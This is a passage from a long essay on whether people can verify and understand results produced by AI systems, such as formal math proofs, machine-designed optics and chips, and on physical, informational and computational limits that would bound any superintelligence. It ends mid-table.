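On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. According to the Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9 per cent. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and nearly all the results came from a single agent given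 a single prompt.

These papers are at very different stages of checking. About 45 per cent came with Lean code. By mid-November the authors had retracted three of the others because of a sign error. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that many of the papers had not yet gone through the necessary tests, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

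Anyone told that a paper in this collection "has been checked in Lean" therefore needs to ask which statement Lean checked. Even if every proof is right, mathematicians could not have understood all 372 groups in two months.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The real count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the size of these deviations to the zeta function, which takes in a complex number and gives back another. He conjectured that, apart from some simple exceptions, every input for which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the count of primes stays as close to the estimate as possible. Mathematicians had checked trillions of these zeros by computer, but there are infinitely many.

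Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified both the statement and the proof. They had dealt with each of the ways a Lean proof can mislead:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
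2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

The mathematician James Maynard told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. A physics student publicly claimed to have found a flaw, but Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the experts still think the proof is correct.

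Mathematicians had long expected the hypothesis to be true. But they did not foresee this argument, and so far nobody understands it, Litt says in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Alpöge had chosen the general approach, but Claude supplied crucial steps. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

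Alpöge says the work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. At 400 words a page, reading them at the speed of ordinary prose would take more than three years of full-time work, and mathematics takes much longer to read. But he expects that most of the argument will be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. Understanding may also come from a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

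The proof is the clearest case so far of people knowing that a machine's solution is correct without being able to explain why. Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have released it in this form. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that the work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

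### Designs for machines

Designs for physical devices need a different check, because a simulation may leave out something that matters.

Dharna and colleagues mention quantum-optics experiments, designed by a computer, that researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later validated. They come from work by the physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues in Vienna. Krenn's program Melvin combined components such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters, calculated what light each arrangement would produce, and kept the useful ones. In 2018 the Vienna group built an experiment based on one of Melvin's designs. It entangled three photons, each with three possible states instead of the usual two. (Entangled particles give linked results even when physicists measure them far apart.)

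Krenn struggled to see why another of the program's solutions worked. He and his colleagues eventually recognised an idea from a 1991 experiment. If the light from two crystals travels along exactly the same path, it is impossible to tell which crystal a photon came from, and physicists can use this to entangle photons. The group published a general version of the idea in 2017 and could then use it to design further experiments themselves.

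In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published more than 50 computer-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. In simulations that allowed for realistic experimental limits, the designs outperformed plans for the next generation of detectors. The researchers could explain the ideas behind some designs that had at first looked strange to them. Nobody has built any of these detectors, which would be kilometres long, so their performance is still a prediction.

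Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University used a neural network to design metal patterns for radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. Engineers usually combine a few familiar shapes, but the network's patterns look random. The group made some of the chips and measured their performance. Sengupta said people can't really understand the patterns, though the patterns can work better than conventional ones. He also said the software sometimes produces faulty designs, which engineers have to correct.

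Sengupta knows the laws that govern every part of such a chip and can calculate how a given pattern will respond to a signal, but he has no short explanation of why this pattern is better than the alternatives. Thompson's evolved circuit was much harder to predict, because it failed in simulation.

### Keeping two records

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, proposed in October that scientists record separately which findings they have verified and which they have understood. A finding is verified if someone has checked it by a method the scientific community accepts, such as a formal proof or an independent replication. It is also understood if members of the community can explain it, defend it and challenge it. They suggest four rules:

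- A paper that reports an AI's result should say whether any human can explain why the result holds.
- A paper that relies on a result nobody understands should say so.
- Funders and institutions should pay for and reward the work of understanding verified results.
- Researchers should begin with the results whose failure would do the most damage, or on which many others depend.

The proposal would not stop anyone from using a verified result. Heidari and Mohseni point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works. They worry that people who can't explain a result may be unable to tell when it will fail, or to carry on if they lose access to the system that produced it.

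The rule about reliance would matter immediately for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians have published many theorems that they proved by assuming it is true. Alpöge's proof turns these theorems into established results, but they now all depend on an argument that nobody yet understands or can explain.

A label with only two values leaves out partial understanding, however. Buckmaster could explain the strategy of his Euler proof before he had put every step into readable form, and a chip designer may understand the equations but not the pattern. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding is a matter of degree. They also expect reviewers to question authors who claim to understand a result, which would make false claims easier to catch. Another test is whether people can do something new with the idea, as Sawin did with the dots.

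More than two dozen Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. If companies release verified results faster than mathematicians can absorb them, the proportion that anyone understands will fall, even as the number understood rises.

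### Solutions that people can recognise

Most of these solutions surprised people, but people could still confirm that they were correct. In the notation used earlier, the systems found strategies s outside the part of S that people had searched, but the estimate h(s) rose to the real value v(s) once people used their tools. This was true even of the Riemann proof, which people confirmed with a proof checker rather than through their own insight. The systems were uncontainable in the plain sense on these problems, but the results give little evidence that they were strongly uncontainable.

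They are also weak evidence that people will recognise solutions in other fields. People wrote all the rules of a formal proof, as they did for chess, but nobody has an equivalent of Lean for medicine or economics. If an AI system produced a 250,000-page argument that a new tax would end unemployment, economists could not certify it in a day by running a program.

Companies also choose which results to publish, and they prefer those that others can check. If a system produced 100 correct solutions and its owners published only the 30 that people could verify, readers would not see that people had been unable to verify the other 70. Failures also go unreported. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems at a claimed cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had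 not said how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on and failed to solve.

| Result | Did people foresee it? | Check and time taken | Can experts explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance arrangement | No, most expected the opposite | Mathematicians, under two weeks | Yes, and Sawin improved it |
| Cycle double cover proof | The theorem, but not the key step | Favourable early assessment, full check pending in July | Yes |
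| Forced Navier–Stokes blow-up | The general approach | Lean, 17 hours including writing the code | The main mechanism |
| Riemann proof | The theorem, but not the argument | Lean and independent checkers, one day | Not yet |
| Quantum-optics designs | No | Laboratory tests, within a few years | Yes, for the main idea |
| Gravitational-wave detectors | No | Simulation only | Some of them |
| Radio-frequency chips | No | Measurements on finished chips | The physics, but not the patterns |

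## Limits that hold for any intelligence

When mathematicians verify a machine's proof, they learn that the system can do at least that much. An argument about what no system will ever do has to cover solutions nobody has seen. People had the core of such an argument for air conditioners before the air conditioner was invented.

An air conditioner takes an amount of heat Q out of a room, uses an amount of work W to do it, and releases Q + W as heat outdoors. Physicists keep track of this with entropy. A body that gives up heat Q at absolute temperature T loses Q/T of entropy, and a body that receives the heat gains Q/T. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total never falls. The machine ends each cycle in the state in which it began, so the outdoor air must gain at least as much entropy as the room loses:

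(Q + W)/T_out ≥ Q/T_in,

which rearranges to

Q/W ≤ T_in/(T_out − T_in).

A room at 22 °C is 295 degrees above absolute zero, and outdoor air at 35 °C is 308 degrees above it. An air conditioner working between these temperatures can therefore remove at most 295/13, or about 23, units of heat for each unit of work. To remove 3 kilowatts of heat, any machine needs at least 132 watts.

This derivation doesn't depend on a refrigerant or a compressor, so the limit also covers designs that no human would think of. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the core of the argument in 1824, ten years before Perkins patented his cooling machine. Carnot reasoned that if any engine were more efficient than a perfectly reversible one, it could drive the reversible engine backwards and produce perpetual motion. He wrongly believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, but his limit still held after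 physicists abandoned that theory.

Ordinary room air conditioners remove three or four units of heat per unit of work, so a superhuman designer could improve on them by at most a factor of about six. This bound is much more useful than the householder's certainty that no plan would cool his house by a thousand degrees.

Chemists are certain that no recipe turns lead into gold. This is a limit of the same kind, and Arbital extends it to arbitrarily intelligent agents that use non-radioactive reagents. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so turning lead into gold requires removing three protons. Chemical reactions typically involve about a millionth of the energy needed to knock protons out of a nucleus. Physicists can do it with an accelerator. Between 2015 and 2018, near misses between lead nuclei at the CERN laboratory produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, which together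 weighed 29 trillionths of a gram.

### What a controller can gain by looking

An agent's information also limits how precisely it can steer events. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem about this in 2000. They compared a controller that acts blindly with one that first measures the thing it controls. Let ΔH be the number of bits by which a controller reduces the uncertainty about that thing's state, and let I be the number of bits of information about the state that its measurement provides. Then

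ΔH with measurement ≤ (best ΔH without measurement) + I.

A round tray has eight slots, and a ball is hidden in one of them. Each slot is equally likely, so the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A controller can turn the tray by any number of slots and has to bring the ball to the front. Without a measurement, the ball is equally likely to be in any position after every turn, so the change in uncertainty, ΔH, is 0.

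Now suppose a one-bit sensor reports whether the ball is in the front or back half of the tray. If the controller turns the tray halfway round whenever the ball is at the back, the ball always ends up in the front half, leaving 2 bits of uncertainty. No controller can do better, however intelligent. The sensor can give only two reports, so the controller can choose at most two different turns, and each turn moves the ball to the front slot from exactly one starting slot. The ball can therefore reach the front slot from at most two of the eight starting slots, a chance of at most 25 per cent. If the sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, its report provides 0.53 bits of information, and at least 2.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

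But the blind term in the formula can be large. If the controller can tilt the tray so the ball always rolls to the front, it removes all 3 bits without looking. Funnels and fences work the same way. An agent that lacks information about a system can sometimes use force or good design instead.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Any investigator needs the answers to about 20 yes-or-no questions to find the one working drug among a million equally likely candidates, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. A better theory would help by making some candidates much likelier than others before the first test. So a superhuman system could learn far more than people do from the same data, but it could not extract more information than the data contain.

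### Twelve bounces

No realistic measurement of a chaotic system provides enough information to predict its behaviour for long, because small uncertainties grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyses an idealised version of the game. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The player launches a ball and wants it to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

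Suppose the player's aim is off by a tiny distance d:

1. The ball hits the disk at a slightly different point. The surface there faces in a direction that differs by an angle of at least d/R.
2. A ball reflects at the angle at which it arrives, so the error in its new direction is at least 2d/R.
3. The ball travels at least L to the next disk, by which time it is at least (2L/R)d away from its intended path.

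With these measurements, 2L/R is 5. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, so 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 240 million. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. A ball that the player expects to hit the middle of the next disk may miss it completely.

| Error at launch | Bounces before it reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
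| 0.1 mm | 3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6 |
| Width of an atom | 12 |
| Quantum limit for an 80-gram ball | about 22 |

Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision that quantum mechanics permits, which is too pessimistic for an object as heavy as a pinball. If the ball weighs 80 grams and takes a twentieth of a second to cross each gap, the quantum limit is roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, the last row of the table. Nobody could reach that precision with real disks, because disks made of atoms are not perfectly round. The mistake hardly affects the argument, since ten million times more precision makes only ten more bounces predictable.

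The limit applies to a player who launches the ball and then leaves it alone. Heninger points out that professionals instead catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a high-scoring ramp that returns it to them, so it spends little time among the disks.

A player who could touch the ball during its flight could also steer it. Each bounce adds at least log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty, so by Touchette and Lloyd's theorem the player has to gather at least that much information per bounce to keep the error from growing. A good camera would easily provide it. The corrections could be tiny, because the disks amplify pushes just as they amplify errors. A nudge of 0.1 mm moves the ball by more than a centimetre after three bounces. But a player who stopped watching or nudging would lose control within a few bounces.

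Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos sets a low limit on some abilities. They suggest that it may make people harder to manipulate, since single neurons can behave chaotically, although they say nobody knows how much this affects the brain as a whole. Critics reply that people have reached the Moon despite living in the same chaotic world, by relying on the parts of it that they could predict or control. Chaos would limit a superhuman system to roughly human achievements only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities, and nobody has shown that they have.

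An opponent can also create uncertainty on purpose. A person who chooses between rock, paper and scissors by rolling a die will do as well on average against a superhuman player as against a child, as long as the player cannot see or influence the die.

### Two weeks of weather

The weather is the standard example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they become less accurate than the location's historical averages. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and his colleagues estimated that reducing the errors in the starting measurements tenfold would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. They put the ultimate limit on predicting ordinary day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at about two weeks.

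That figure is an estimate from computer models of the atmosphere, not a theorem. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington challenged it using GraphCast, a weather model Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. They adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecasts matched what had happened. This cut the error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

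But Vonich and Hakim chose the starting conditions using the later weather, which a forecaster wouldn't have. When they gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, its error fell by no more than 21 per cent, which suggests that many of the adjustments had probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Learned models may also be a poor guide to the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that one of them failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, and that growth is the reason for expecting a limit. The experiment makes the two-week figure less certain, but nobody has used the method to forecast real weather a month ahead.

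People can still predict a great deal beyond the limit. Five years from now, July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a given day. Forecasts like this fail only if the statistics change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson note that this can happen in more complicated systems.

### A question no program can always answer

Computer scientists have proved limits that would hold even with perfect measurements. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof is short:

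1. Suppose there is a program H that always decides correctly.
2. Write another program, D, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when it receives its own text as input.
3. If H answers "it stops", D runs forever. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong.

Problems like this are called undecidable. The proof applies to any mind that a computer could run, however intelligent, but it only rules out a single method that works for all programs. A program that just counts to ten will clearly stop, and programmers can also write a program so that they can prove in advance how it will behave. Undecidability therefore doesn't prevent people from proving a limit on a particular system, though they can't count on succeeding with one that somebody else wrote.

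Turing's proof also requires unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or repeat itself forever. In principle, an observer could find out which by waiting, but with only 300 bits, the wait could be longer than 10⁹⁰ steps. For real computers, the important limits concern how long a calculation takes.

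### Limits that rest on a conjecture

Researchers usually judge such limits by how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" can all be satisfied at once. Each condition involves three letters that can be true or false. With n letters, there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which are true. Faster methods need about 1.31ⁿ steps instead of checking every choice, but that number still grows exponentially.

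In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than 0. Nobody has proved it, but researchers have used it to derive limits for many other problems. For example, if the hypothesis is true, there is essentially no better way to find k people in a large group who all know one another than to try every set of k people.

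In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the hypothesis. These are the candidate refutations that Genewein and colleagues mention. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Apart from a less important factor, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

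where O stands for an unknown constant multiple. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c can work.

It grows only slightly more slowly, though. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the method needs 2ⁿ steps for 65,536 letters, the same as trying every choice. It would overtake the 1.31ⁿ methods only for lists with more than 10¹⁶⁰ letters, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So the hypothesis could be false and still be a good guide to what this method can do on any real computer, though later methods may be faster.

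The refutation is very probably correct, but its official review may still be under way. OpenAI published a Lean proof, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs. Fortnow hadn't verified the result but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long publicly doubted the hypothesis. In December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described the results as claims.

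If a limit rests on a false conjecture, it may still be true, but the conjecture is no longer a reason to believe it. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimates that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Other limits are unaffected. For example, Computational Complexity explains that the new method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Converting that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

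The best-known conjecture in the field, that P and NP are different, also remains unproven, though most experts believe it. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer that quickly when given suitable evidence, such as a route. If the two classes are different, some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

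AI systems have also produced claimed proofs of limits. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc, while the determinant is ad − bc. There is a fast way to calculate large determinants, but Valiant conjectured that there is none for permanents. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), both proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps for a table with n rows, far more than this lower bound. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*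 (2026) reports that three independently written checkers had accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, but that no one had publicly documented a full review by human mathematicians.

A day later, OpenAI claimed to have settled how quickly a computer can multiply two n × n tables of numbers, a central operation in modern AI. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and many experts were confident that the exponent could be lowered to 2, or as close to 2 as anyone liked. OpenAI's model had already found a method with exponent 9/4 in October, and in November it produced a proof that no method has a lower one. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more shocked that an AI could prove such a limit at all than by the value itself. For tables with a thousand rows, ignoring constant factors that may be very large, the schoolbook method takes a billion steps and an exponent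 of 9/4 gives 5.6 million, compared with the roughly one million the experts had hoped for. They had overestimated what algorithms could achieve, the opposite of the mistake that people who trusted the exponential time hypothesis seem to have made.

### A shortest route through Sweden

All these results about running time concern the worst case. A problem can be hard in general and still have an exact solution within reach in the case somebody cares about. On 18 March 2003 the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 map units long. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so any improvement could save at most 69 units. In May 2004 they proved that no route was shorter than Helsgaun's. According to Eurasia Review, the total work would have taken a single computer of the time about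 85 years.

No intelligence will ever find a shorter route on that map. The researchers established this without examining every route, even though the general travelling salesman problem is hard. A superhuman system may likewise be able to solve a practical problem whose general version is hard. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often need far less computing than the worst-case limits suggest.

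### The best agent on average

So far, each limit has concerned one kind of task. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent, AIXI, that sets a ceiling on intelligence in general. AIXI works as follows:

1. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including the rewards available there.
2. It gives each environment a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that needs 10 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20.
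3. After every observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the observation best.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the environments by weight.

Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all these environments, using the same starting weights. By construction, no agent scores higher than AIXI. The DeepMind report calls the framework today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but Hutter and Legg co-wrote that report and are not neutral judges of the framework's importance.

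Computers can only approximate AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. AIXI also isn't the best agent in every environment, because its score is an average across all of them. For example, a chess program with an endgame table would beat it at first, because AIXI would have to learn the rules from experience. Genewein and colleagues add that the original theory treats the agent as separate from its environment, although later work has tried to fix this. They also argue that performance averaged over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for our world.

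AIXI gives no usable figure for an upper bound, because nobody can calculate how well it would do at curing a disease or running a company. We therefore can't say how far below it people or present AI systems are.

### How far away the physical limits are

Genewein and colleagues also list the limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

| Kind of limit | Their examples |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of light; the least energy needed to erase a bit; the greatest speed of computation; the most information that fits in a given space |
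| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately take as long as they take |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible to make with finite space and energy, and others take time and resources |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Problems that take too long to solve |
| Logic | Undecidable questions, and true statements that a given set of axioms cannot prove |

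They concede that these limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could stop ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

Physics limits how fast any computer can run, but that limit is far above the speed of today's hardware. In 2000 Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass into energy for computing could therefore perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. A leading AI chip performs around 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per second. Even if each of those counts as 10,000 elementary operations, Lloyd's limit is still more than 10³⁰ times higher. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. At that rate,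 it would take about 170 years to grow by a factor of 10³⁰.

Nobody could build Lloyd's computer, since its interior would resemble a small piece of the Big Bang. His limit is correct as far as anyone knows, but a government can learn almost nothing from it about what an AI system might do in the next ten years. Carnot's limit is much more useful because existing machines are already within a factor of ten of it.

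### Why nobody has visited

Arbital suggests that what other agents in the universe have apparently failed to do is also evidence of limits. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old. A civilisation that spread at one-hundredth of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. If some undiscovered law allowed travel faster than light, visitors could have reached us from far more places, so their absence would be even harder to explain. Their absence is therefore some evidence against such a law, and so against the possibility of the most powerful agents we can imagine.

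The absence of alien visitors is evidence against faster-than-light travel, but its strength depends on how common spacefaring civilisations are. Suppose the region from which slower-than-light travellers could have reached us produces 0.1 such civilisations on average. The chance of no visitors is then e^(−0.1), or about 90 per cent. If faster-than-light travel let visitors reach us from a region with 100 times as many galaxies, the average would be 10 and the chance of no visitors would be e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. An initial estimate of 1 per cent for the chance of such travel would then fall to about one in two million. But if civilisations are a thousand times rarer, the chance of no visitors is 99.99 per cent without faster-than-light travel and 99 per cent with it, so the estimate stays at about 1 per cent.

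Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord concluded that there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, which would explain why we see no one else. Powerful agents might also not want to travel, or might leave no traces that we would recognise. And if they take over every planet they reach, people could only have evolved somewhere they had not yet reached, so we would see an empty sky in either case.

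The argument also applies only to abilities whose use people would notice across interstellar distances, so an empty sky is no evidence about whether an AI system on Earth could design a virus.

### What would have to be wrong

Each of these limits holds only under certain conditions. The table gives the most important condition for each and a way it could fail.

| Limit | What it assumes | How that could fail |
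|---|---|---|
| At most 23 units of heat per unit of work | The machine has to release the heat into air at 35 °C | There is somewhere colder to send it |
| No gold from lead | The agent has only chemical reactions | It gains access to a reactor or an accelerator |
| Touchette and Lloyd's theorem | People have counted all the agent's information and all its blind actions | It has a source of information nobody noticed |
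| 12 bounces of a pinball | Nobody touches the ball after launch | The player can make corrections |
| Two weeks of weather | Small errors grow as they do in current models | The models exaggerate the growth |
| Undecidability | One method has to handle every program | The question concerns one program, or a simple class of them |
| Limits derived from the exponential time hypothesis | The hypothesis is true | It is very probably false |
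| AIXI's top score | The average over all computable environments is what matters | People care about one environment |
| Lloyd's limit on computing | Quantum mechanics holds under extreme conditions | Physicists discover new laws |
| The Fermi argument | Powerful civilisations are common and visible | They are rare or leave no traces |

The row for Lloyd's limit is the only one where the main worry is that the physics is wrong. The second law could also be false, but physicists have tested it for nearly two centuries, and it still held after relativity and quantum mechanics. People are much more likely to miss a source of information, such as a stray signal from Thompson's tone generator, or to apply a true law to the wrong set of options.

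The householder's first idea shows how easily this can happen. If he is allowed to use a river at 15 °C, heat will flow unaided from his room into the water, and he needs only enough work to move the water. He can then remove far more than 23 units of heat per unit of work without breaking the second law, because whoever calculated the limit assumed that the heat had to go into the hot air outside.

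## Claimed ceilings on practical abilities

Most of the abilities people hope for or fear in a superhuman system have no proven limit like Carnot's. No theorem gives the time such a system would need to cure a disease, or the number of people it could persuade. Those who claim a ceiling on these abilities usually argue from how the world works, for example that experiments take time or that the best people may already be close to the best possible performance.

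### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, argued against one such ceiling with a short story. On an Earth where people as able as Einstein are common, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes a picture of about half a megabyte. Another picture arrives every ten years. By the third picture, physicists have worked out much of the physics of the world the pictures show, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

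Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used very little of the information available in what he observed. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite theory. He accepts that there is a limit, since nobody can expect a single yes-or-no observation to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But he objects that people hear "limited" and assume a limit of a familiar size.

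The computational physicist titotal replied in 2023 that far too many theories fit the frames. In Newton's theory every mass attracts every other, but a webcam could never show this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The figure titotal gives is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than another apple at that distance pulls it. A viewer who knew nothing of the Earth's mass would see two apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which if anything counts against Newton. A constant downward push from the ground or a camera on an accelerating spaceship would explain the frames more simply.

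The frames can't favour Einstein over Newton either. After any observation,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if Einstein is right) / (probability if Newton is right).

An apple falls about 2 centimetres during three frames of an ordinary webcam video. The predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by roughly a billionth of that distance, less than the width of an atom, so the video is equally likely under both theories and doesn't change the odds between them. If general relativity takes 20 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, a reasoner that weights theories by simplicity, as AIXI does, will give it about a millionth of the weight of Newton's theory both before the first frame and after the third.

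Much therefore depends on what "under consideration" means. AIXI considers every computable theory before it has seen anything, so for AIXI the claim is trivially true. For the claim to matter, general relativity has to be worth testing after three frames. That requires the true laws to be short compared with their rivals and the system to be able to search an enormous number of theories. Einstein's route gives Yudkowsky a little support, because it began with the thought that a person in free fall can't feel gravity, which is closely related to titotal's spaceship. But Einstein also had decades of experimental results on how light and electricity behave.

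titotal needs the simpler theories to take nearly all the weight, and the frames to contain no other useful clue. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that the apple itself is a clue, since a world needs a good deal of physics before it can contain fruit. titotal has an answer to this: the apple and the grass that illustrate the essay are computer graphics, and the software that made them includes neither theory of gravity.

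titotal seems right about what three frames can establish. But this is a limit on a system with almost no evidence, and titotal concedes that no real AI would be in that position. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s with equipment designed for the purpose, and any system that reads about it can use his result. titotal also expects that an AI with the same experiments would find the laws of physics much faster than people did.

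Genewein and colleagues imagine training a present-day language model on as much text as usual, but limiting that text to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity. This claim is about how current models learn, so it could be true even if Yudkowsky is right about an ideal reasoner.

### What more intelligence cannot hurry

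Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) how much additional intelligence helps when something else is in short supply. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He named five things that could hold back even a very capable system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
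- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, as happened with supersonic passenger flight.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Despite the obstacles he listed, Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He also thought that intelligence would gradually make it possible to get around most of the obstacles, for instance through new laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

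His forecast depends on a strong assumption about the first obstacle. In the earlier formula, a project takes T₁/k + T₂ years, where T₂ is the time for experiments that can't be sped up. If 50 years of biology are to fit into 5, T₂ can be at most 5 years, however large k is. So at least nine-tenths of the 50 years must be time that better thinking, or running more experiments at once, could save. If unavoidable waiting makes up a third of the 50 years, the same work would take at least about 17 years.

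Amodei's list concerns what a capable system can do in the world, while Genewein and colleagues list obstacles to building such a system. They call these obstacles frictions and suggest something that might overcome each one. The last column gives the kind of limit each friction would set if nothing overcame it.

| Friction | What might overcome it | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
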